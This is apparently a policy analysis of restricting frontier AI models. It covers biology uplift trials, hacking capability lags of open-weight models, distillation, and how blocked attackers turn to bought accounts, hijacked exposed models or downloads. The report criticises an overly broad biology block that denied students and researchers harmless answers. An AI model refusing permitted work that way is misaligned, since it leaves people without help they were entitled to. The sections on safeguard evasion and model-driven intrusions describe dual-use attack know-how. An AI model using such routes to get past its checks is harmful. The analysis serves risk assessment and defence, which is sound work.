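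The other results were slightly more favourable to AI:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among regular attenders. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The low end of that range would mean that AI made success less likely.

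Participants had trouble getting good advice and recognising bad advice. The models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and beginners couldn't easily spot the mistake. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI lost some confidence in it, while the group without it became more confident that it would have helped.

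The trial is good evidence that models in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The experiment also made some things easier than they would be for a terrorist. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, hide their work or combine their results into a finished product. But they could not study at home and had only eight weeks, less time than a determined group would have.

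Later models may help more because they have more biological knowledge and make fewer errors. Specialised systems can also check genetic sequences or control laboratory equipment, and people have become better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do. Their trial also compared AI with no AI, so it did not measure how much a frontier model adds over its best substitute.

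### Two thresholds for dangerous biology

Anthropic judges its newer models against two thresholds it has defined. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones.

In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model performed much like Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic had been less confident about the original Mythos 5, calling that decision "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

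Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a test in which people had 16 hours to work on a scenario with the model's help. Graders estimated that someone without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the results, compared with 8.4 days for results produced with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model searched the literature and analysed data well but misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

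The trial's result and the finding that these models have reached CB-1 can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The models are a year or more newer than those in the trial, and someone with a basic technical background may recognise errors that a complete beginner would miss. Treating a model as dangerous is also a precaution, which requires less evidence than proving that the model helps.

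The evidence behind the judgments about CB-2 is weaker. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of the threshold, but he objects that Anthropic has not said what score would meet it. He also doubts that this method would give warning of a sudden improvement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the decision on that earlier model depended mostly on people's assessments of the model's judgment and ideas. Such assessments are slow to repeat, and a better way of using the same model could make them out of date.

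Anthropic acts on these judgments through the biology safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos. Biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos itself, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions in the first version of Fable because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company reduced the blocks by about 85% but still barred fields such as virology and toxicology. Students and medical researchers had therefore lost a useful tool for two months, mostly for asking harmless questions.

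### When a small added chance is enough

Restrictions could still be justified despite the burden on researchers, because even a tiny reduction in an attacker's success rate matters if the potential harm is enormous.

Suppose that, without AI, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills a million people. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, as in Hong's rough estimate for laboratory tasks, the chance would rise to 1.4 in 10,000, adding an average of 40 deaths a year. A government willing to spend $10 million to save a life should be willing to spend up to $400 million a year to remove that added risk. By comparison, if withholding frontier models prevented 1% of the $893 million in AI-related fraud reported to the FBI in 2025, it would save about $9 million.

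The trial also could not have reliably detected an increase this small, so its result is compatible with both a risk that justifies expensive restrictions and no added risk.

The example's result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that attackers have no other model. If a freely available one already made success 1.3 times as likely, withholding the frontier model would save 10 lives a year instead of 40. That would still be worth $100 million, far more than in the case of fraud.

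The other is the starting risk, which nobody knows. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the same AI would add 0.4 deaths a year, and removing that added risk would be worth only $4 million. The record of Aum and al-Qaeda suggests that the starting risk is low, but two failures are too few to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

The same reasoning could justify restricting almost anything, including the videos that the trial's participants found so useful, unless it also counts the harm that restrictions cause. If blocking biology questions slowed medical research enough to cause 40 deaths a year, the benefit in the first example would disappear. Narrow restrictions are therefore easier to defend, and Anthropic's move away from blocking nearly all biology was probably an improvement.

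Glazzard and colleagues also argue that money and attention devoted to an unlikely catastrophe are unavailable for other counterterrorism work. This objection is strong against a large new government programme but weaker against safeguards that a company funds itself, though its customers still bear part of the cost.

### Controls on materials

A model can't supply the physical ingredients of a weapon, so governments can also try to stop attackers from getting those. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common safeguards, so that terrorists can't pick whichever country's models are less strict. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, replying in the same collection, supports sharing information and basic safety standards, but also recommends screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA and similar molecules.

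Unlike restrictions on models, screening applies equally to someone advised by a frontier model, an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, or a textbook, and it still applies when a better model appears online. If open models eventually match today's frontier models in biology, controls on materials will probably prevent more harm in the long run than restrictions on models.

Controls on biological materials are not easy to enforce. O'Hanlon notes that biological laboratories, unlike nuclear plants, have no large and distinctive buildings for inspectors to find, and that governments have never agreed on a way to verify the treaty against biological weapons. Screening also works only if nearly all suppliers take part. Hong's trial can't show how much of a barrier obtaining materials is, because the organisers gave participants their materials.

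Screening is weakest against people with a legitimate reason to order dangerous materials. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Such people may already have a laboratory, a supplier that trusts them, and the practical skill that Aum lacked. An AI company that can see their prompts may notice warning signs that their supplier would miss.

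## How far available models lag behind restricted ones

Several teams have measured the capability lag for hacking, which is how long freely available models take to gain an ability after a frontier model first has it. Their estimates range from about two months to most of a year, partly because hacking involves several kinds of work. To use a new flaw, an attacker has to search a large body of code for places worth examining, spot the flaw, confirm it is real, build an exploit and run the intrusion. Cheap models are nearly as good as frontier models at spotting a flaw in code that someone has already picked out. In the summer of 2026 they were much further behind at building exploits, although the best open-weight model had begun to catch up by October.

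### Spotting a flaw in code picked out beforehand

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, AISLE tested how much of the model's work cheap models could repeat. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. The company sells its own system for finding and repairing flaws, so it gains if customers believe they can do without Mythos.

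AISLE isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and asked each model about it in a single message, without tools. The first flaw had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years and let an outsider take full control of any machine running a particular file-sharing service. All eight models found it. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

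The FreeBSD flaw is a common one in which a program copies incoming data into a space too small to hold it. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is subtler, because a comparison between two numbers goes wrong only when they are very far apart. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole OpenBSD flaw and proposed nearly the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Qwen3 32B judged the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly but wrongly called the OpenBSD code robust.

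A reader then noticed that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. AISLE responded by giving six of the models both versions, three times each. Every model found the real flaw every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b recognised in all three runs that the repaired code was safe.

| Model | Repaired FreeBSD code: correct runs | OpenBSD flaw: AISLE's grade |
|---|---|---|
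| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | C |

False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which are flawed, and a model spots all ten but also flags 1% of the sound ones. A reviewer gets about 110 reports. If the model flags half of the sound functions, the reviewer gets about 5,000 reports for the same ten flaws. An attacker can discard false reports automatically by trying to crash a copy of the program, but that takes a model that can turn a suspected flaw into a working test.

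AISLE also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the usual protections were missing. They chose the right general technique, though one cited system functions that don't exist. The harder problem was space, since Mythos's attack needed more than 1,000 bytes and the flaw left room for about 304. Mythos had split the attack across 15 network requests, which none of the cheap models proposed. Several suggested other workarounds, but AISLE did not test them, and Fort accepts that devising solutions like the 15-request split may be what sets Mythos apart.

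Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security work lies in the system around the model. The experiment gives this only limited support, because AISLE did the searching itself and sometimes hinted at what to look for. He calls the results an upper bound on what the same models would do in a fully automatic search. AISLE's record is better evidence, since its system has found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025, and much of that work predates the Mythos announcement. But the system used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so this doesn't show that small open models could have done the same.

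### Searching a whole file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested part of the work that AISLE had done for its models. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, asked five models to find the same two flaws. It ran each test eight times, first with the whole file and then with only the flawed function. Three were frontier models on general sale (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the others were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus.

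No model produced a complete and correct account of either flaw when given the whole file. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two runs, and Opus 4.6 mentioned it in seven, but only after attributing the flaw to something else. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw in all eight runs. Qwen mentioned the right function every time but made it the main finding only once.

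The models did better when given only the function, but they were still unreliable. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified part of how the FreeBSD flaw works in all eight runs. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 gave all three parts of the explanation once, and Gemini failed every time. DeepSeek described the flaw correctly in one run but then concluded that the code was safe.

The results are weak evidence of how far open models lag. Semgrep calls both DeepSeek and Qwen open source, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Qwen 3.6-plus as available only through its maker's service. The DeepSeek model was almost a year old. Semgrep's summary also lists no DeepSeek successes on the FreeBSD function, but its run-by-run scores include at least three.

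The two tests are compatible. AISLE showed that cheap models can recognise a flaw once someone has narrowed the search, and Semgrep showed that narrowing the search is a large part of the work, even for the frontier models then on sale. Neither tested Mythos Preview. An attacker can partly avoid the search by writing a scaffold that feeds a cheap model one function after another, but this produces many false alarms.

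It is also unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than in the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

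Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that much of Mythos Preview's advantage is in confirming them. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a flaw is real. This greatly helps both defenders with few reviewers and attackers who want to leave a machine searching overnight.

### Building the exploit

Mythos Preview's lead is clearest in building exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into a single index, and most of them measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month, was about three months ahead.

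In July 2026 the best open-weight models were far behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and awards points for each step towards taking control. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the leading open-weight model. But Kimi K3 never reached the last step, at which the attacker can run any code. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

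A skilled person might be able to finish an exploit that Kimi K3 had half built, but a score of 32% is little more useful than a score of zero to someone who depends on the model.

This difference began to shrink within weeks. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained by having it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models compared on ExploitBench. It beat both of them on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, with a score of 84.5%. Epoch AI had already judged that CyberGym scores were close to the highest a model can reach, so this lead means less than it seems to. Because of the model's abilities, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access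 first.

Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. At the end of October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once.

As with exploit_agent's attacks, the published fix showed where to look. The task also differs from the test that Kimi K3 failed, so the two results don't show exactly how much open models had improved. But they weaken one of the better arguments for restriction, that attackers need a frontier model most in the days between a fix's release and its installation. A criminal gang can afford $1,000, and nobody can cut off its access to a model it has already downloaded.

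### Running the whole intrusion

AISI tests whether models can carry out complete attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in vulnerabilities. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

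Anthropic had expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and the model completed the same attack in two of ten attempts. On short expert-level tasks, it scored 71.4%, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could buy the OpenAI model.

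The comparison made the two models look more alike than they were. Some of the early tests used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, and others were so easy for both models that neither could show a lead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. Ten attempts are too few for fine distinctions, however, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

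Open-weight models had got part of the way by July.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed, February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (restricted, April) | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June) | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight from late July) | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models tested by July (closed) | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

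On average, Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6 had five months earlier, but it completed the attack once. UK AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test shows only that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network once it is inside. UK AISI and CAISI add that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

Open models are also cheaper, which lets attackers try more often. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. But V4-Pro didn't get as far as a mid-range Claude model released seven months earlier, and extra runs won't help if it always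 stalls at the same step.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which does cybersecurity work for the American government, used a more realistic network and scored models only on what the network's own records showed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 American and Chinese models. Only one completed every stage of an attack, but four gained full control of the network's central accounts, and all but one of the 18 broke in. The report combines two scores into a Cyber Weapon Index:

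> Cyber Weapon Index = (vulnerability research score + attack progress score) / 2

The first score measures how well a model finds planted and unknown flaws in compiled programs. The second measures how far it gets through an intrusion, with and without a stolen login. The index is the average of the two. Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86 in the original tests, for an index of 80. An addendum has since revised the rankings with newer models. The index is convenient for ranking models but can mislead about risk. A model with scores of 100 and 0 has the same index as one with 50 and 50, although the first may be useless to an attacker who needs both skills and very valuable to one who lacks only exploits.

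By December the best closed models had improved again. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which GLM-5.3 had trailed in August, never did. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so a member of the public could not expect the same help.

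### Turning scores into months

Researchers measure an open model's lag as the time between its release and that of the closed model it matches. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, from February, on AISI's short hacking tasks, a lag of about four months. On the ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, from the previous November, a lag of about seven months. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for the open models of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, but that its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

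| Measured by | What the models did | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General tests | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General tests | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General tests, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Complete attacks on a range, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
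| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models lag further behind in hacking than in general capability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. So no standard correction can turn a general lag into an estimate of the lag in hacking.

The lag varies between skills partly because developers choose which ones to train. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI believes that attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress. Z.ai, however, trained GLM-5.3 for them directly. A developer that does this can catch up in hacking while staying behind in everything else. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, on purpose or by accident. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understated the gap between open and closed models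 by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. Part of that difference may come from running the open models through outside providers that degrade them.

The measured lag also depends on how testers use the models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker can spend weeks adapting a downloaded model and its scaffold to one kind of target. But the best open models need expensive hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match frontier models within a year, so a person working alone at home may wait longer for the same capability than a gang that rents servers.

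These lags are also measured against earlier models. By Barry's estimate, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, so an open model may not match Mythos Preview within six or seven months of April 2026. If open models stay six to seven months behind the old trend, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, they will reach its level after 13 or 14 months, in May or June 2027. With Epoch AI's full range for Mythos Preview's lead, the wait could be nine to 20 months.

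In the earlier example, where 10,000 systems start out exposed and defenders repair a tenth of the remaining ones each month, about a quarter would still be exposed after 13 or 14 months, compared with half after six or seven. This calculation assumes steady progress, but GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits suggest that specialised training may shorten the wait for some skills. It also covers only open-weight models. Closed models with similar skills went on sale within weeks or months, and attackers who can get past their safeguards don't have to wait for an open-weight model.

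### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, a developer gives many tasks to a stronger model, records its answers and any working it shows, and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. This avoids much of the trial and error needed to find good solutions. If open developers depend on distillation, restricting a frontier model keeps attackers from using it and also prevents those developers from training on its outputs.

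Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which could help explain how Chinese models caught up so quickly. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2 appeared, so any copying from the released version must have been fast, which is possible if it happened late in training. But similar answers are weak evidence of how much one model was distilled from another.

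The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the distillation allegations with Kimi K3's failure to complete exploits. This is plausible, because a student model learns from its teacher's outputs, and a commercial model that refuses to write exploits provides very few examples of that skill. But an ordinary lag would also produce this result. Opus 4.6, which Kimi K3 roughly matched on the range, had almost never turned Firefox flaws into working exploits either.

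*Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes the view that copied models do well only on public tests. GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat that model on a private test of ten break-in scenarios based on flaws the testers had found themselves. One flaw allowed attackers to take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 came out two months after Opus 4.6, a much shorter lag than any in the table. Ten scenarios are a small sample, but because the test was private, the result is harder to explain as tuning to a familiar test.

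A model distilled from a stronger one can overtake it because its developer keeps training it. Hacking suits this further training well, since a computer can check whether an exploit works and reward the model without anyone supplying an example answer. GLM-5.3 was trained this way in controlled environments. Distillation probably helps a developer get a model good enough to learn from such practice, and limits on distillation may delay this. They are unlikely to keep hacking skill out of open models permanently, because a developer with enough computing power can let its model learn from its own attempts.

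### Weaknesses in cryptography

A recent case may show whether an ability can remain exclusive to frontier models for long. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms, and both companies are withholding their methods. They told the American government first. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

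The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that, after a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new, valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which protects much of online finance.

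Mathematicians have studied widely used cryptography for decades, so finding a new weakness in it is much harder than finding a careless mistake in a program. No open-weight model is known to have found such a weakness. On this evidence, only the strongest models could make some discoveries in late 2026. But two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that the ability comes with general progress and that other developers will reach it too.

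Using the discovery may take much less skill than making it. AISLE's cheap models could explain a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 17 years once someone gave them the right function. Similarly, an ordinary programmer with an older model might be able to use a published method of attack. Others would know where to search if they learned even the name of the affected algorithm, so the companies have a good reason to keep it secret. They are restricting knowledge as well as a model, and a single leaked document could reveal that knowledge.

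Both companies have moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. If open models took six or seven months to match the unreleased December models, they would do so in June or July 2027, close to the end of that period. It could take longer, because unreleased models are ahead of those that researchers use to measure the lag, or less time, because the lag may be shorter in mathematics than in hacking. Other organisations will probably switch later than these two companies, which know what the weakness is. If the withheld methods can decrypt messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, no delay will protect those messages.

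## What attackers and defenders do when access is cut

The lag of open-weight models holds back only attackers who can't get something better in the meantime. Someone who loses a frontier model may buy another person's account, hijack a model that a stranger pays for, switch to a downloadable model, or give up. Displacement is the move of blocked attackers to another tool, supplier or target. Researchers can measure it by comparing the fall in harm with the fall they would expect if nobody had found a substitute:

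> displacement = 1 − (observed fall in harm ÷ expected fall if nobody found a substitute)

Suppose 100 attackers each have a 30% chance of success with a frontier model, so about 30 would succeed, and then all 100 lose access.

| Response | Attackers | Chance of success | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an account and carry on | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Switch to a weaker model | 70 | 10% | 7 |
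| Give up | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Successful attacks fall from 30 to 13. Without substitutes they would fall to zero, so displacement is 43% (13 of 30), even though 90% of the attackers carry on. The share of users who move elsewhere therefore overstates the share of harm displaced, unless the substitute is as good as the original.

No study has isolated how cutting access to a frontier model affects misuse. Forum advertisements and decoy servers give some idea of where blocked users go. The best evidence for the size of the effect comes from older attack tools.

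### Bought accounts, hijacked models and downloads

Accounts in programmes that relax safeguards for vetted security teams are now being advertised to criminals. In *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a study by the security company ReliaQuest, one forum member calls the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes the only stable option, even though Fable 5 is a smarter model. Another member claimed to have paid $500 for such an account. One seller first asked $140 and later raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. The seller also offered keys to commercial models at 80% below the official price. ReliaQuest could not verify that the seller had anything to sell.

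How long an account lasts matters as much as its price. A $600 account that works for 30 days costs $20 a day, but if the company bans it after two days, it costs $300 a day. As with jailbreaks, the extra cost would deter small-time spammers much more than profitable gangs.

Other attackers hijack unprotected AI models, so the owner pays for the computing and the attacker has no account for a provider to ban. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI service. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. One group of attackers sent it the full instructions for an agent meant to break into websites, steal passwords and install cryptocurrency-mining software.

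Most of the requests only searched for exposed models and files or tried stolen keys, so the total indicates wide interest but doesn't measure how many hijackings succeed. The benefit to the attacker also depends on which model they reach. An exposed private server typically holds an open-weight model that the attacker could have downloaded, whereas a stolen key to a company's paid account may give access to a frontier model.

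ReliaQuest thinks the more lasting shift is towards open-weight models with few or no refusals. Forum members accept weaker answers to get a model they can run privately and that no company can switch off. ReliaQuest still considers safeguards worthwhile because they push attackers to worse tools. This fits the finding that safeguards slow beginners.

### Reports of unauthorised access to Mythos

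In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which helped the group get in. The Next Web adds that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it very probably had access.

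Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that the company had found no sign that the activity went beyond that vendor.

Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. His worry is reasonable, but the group's access isn't evidence that China got in, because the group had an insider. The Russian-speaking criminal group that sought an unreleased Claude model never got access to it.

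Lindner makes a better point about the number of people with access. About 40 companies had the model, and he thinks thousands of their employees could probably use it. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of losing a login or passing it on, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 11% with 100 users and over 99% with 5,000. But a leaked login does less lasting damage than leaked weights, because the company can disable it.

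### Police action against DDoS-for-hire services

The best measurements of displacement concern booters, websites that charge a fee to knock other computers offline with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood the victim with traffic. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. Customers need almost no skill, and some use booters to disconnect opponents from online games.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared police interventions with five years of attack records. Most of the records came from honeypots, decoy machines that attackers mistake for servers they can use to amplify traffic. The researchers also collected the running totals that booters publish about themselves. They used a regression model to estimate how far the number of attacks departed from its usual seasonal pattern after each intervention.

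In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a larger campaign that began in December 2022. They combined two sets of honeypot records with alerts from the security company Netscout and the published totals of 207 booters. Police also redirected visitors from the seized sites to a page the researchers hosted, so the researchers could watch customers look for alternatives.

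| Intervention | What happened | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, October 2016 | A large hacking forum closed its booter market | Significant fall worldwide | 13 weeks |
| British search adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Police warned people searching for booters that the attacks are illegal | Attacks on British targets stopped growing | About six months |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | Police seized 15 web addresses and arrested three operators | Fall of a third | At least 10 weeks |
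| First wave, December 2022 | Police seized 49 addresses, closing half of all working booters | Fall of 20% to 40% | About six weeks at most |
| Second wave, May 2023 | Police seized 13 more addresses | Almost none | – |

If attacks fell by a third for ten weeks and then returned to normal, the 2018 operation prevented about 6% of a year's attacks. The same calculation gives 2% to 5% for the first wave of the later campaign. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but their effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

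Many booters reopened quickly. Of the 48 that police closed in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that police closed the following May came back, typically within two days. Some owners had prepared for this. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a study of the 2018 operation, found that one booter's owner had registered a spare web address six months before the seizure. Three days after the seizure, the new address was among the million most popular websites in the world.

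Most customers did not return when the booters reopened, and the new sites had 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, two major booters survived both waves, and no single service took over the market. Customers probably spread among the remaining services. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited others, so many customers already knew where else to go.

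A booter's customer can usually switch to an equally good service, while someone who loses a frontier model may have to accept a worse one. Switching should therefore undo less of the benefit of restricting AI than of closing booters, at least while open models lag behind frontier ones. But police could close most of the booters through a few American companies, whereas nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Collier and colleagues also consider the booter market unusually vulnerable because it depends on people who do tedious, low-status work to keep the servers running. The operations also included arrests and warnings, so some customers may have stopped out of fear, not because they lost access.

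### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Like frontier models, Cobalt Strike appeals to both security teams and criminals. It lets testers imitate an intruder who controls machines inside a network. Its owner, the American company Fortra, vets buyers, but ransomware gangs have long used pirated copies.

In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information, announced an American court order that let them take down servers and web addresses connected with these copies. Microsoft linked the ransomware involved to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led a week-long police operation against 690 server addresses in 27 countries, and 593 of them were offline by the end of the week.

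Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. The fall was larger and lasted longer than any achieved by a booter operation, but Fortra counted copies of its own product, not attacks, and had an interest in reporting success. Gangs may also have hidden their servers better. They could also switch to alternatives such as Sliver, a free program with similar functions that Microsoft had seen criminals adopt in 2022, before the campaign began. If most gangs switched, the campaign may have prevented very little harm.

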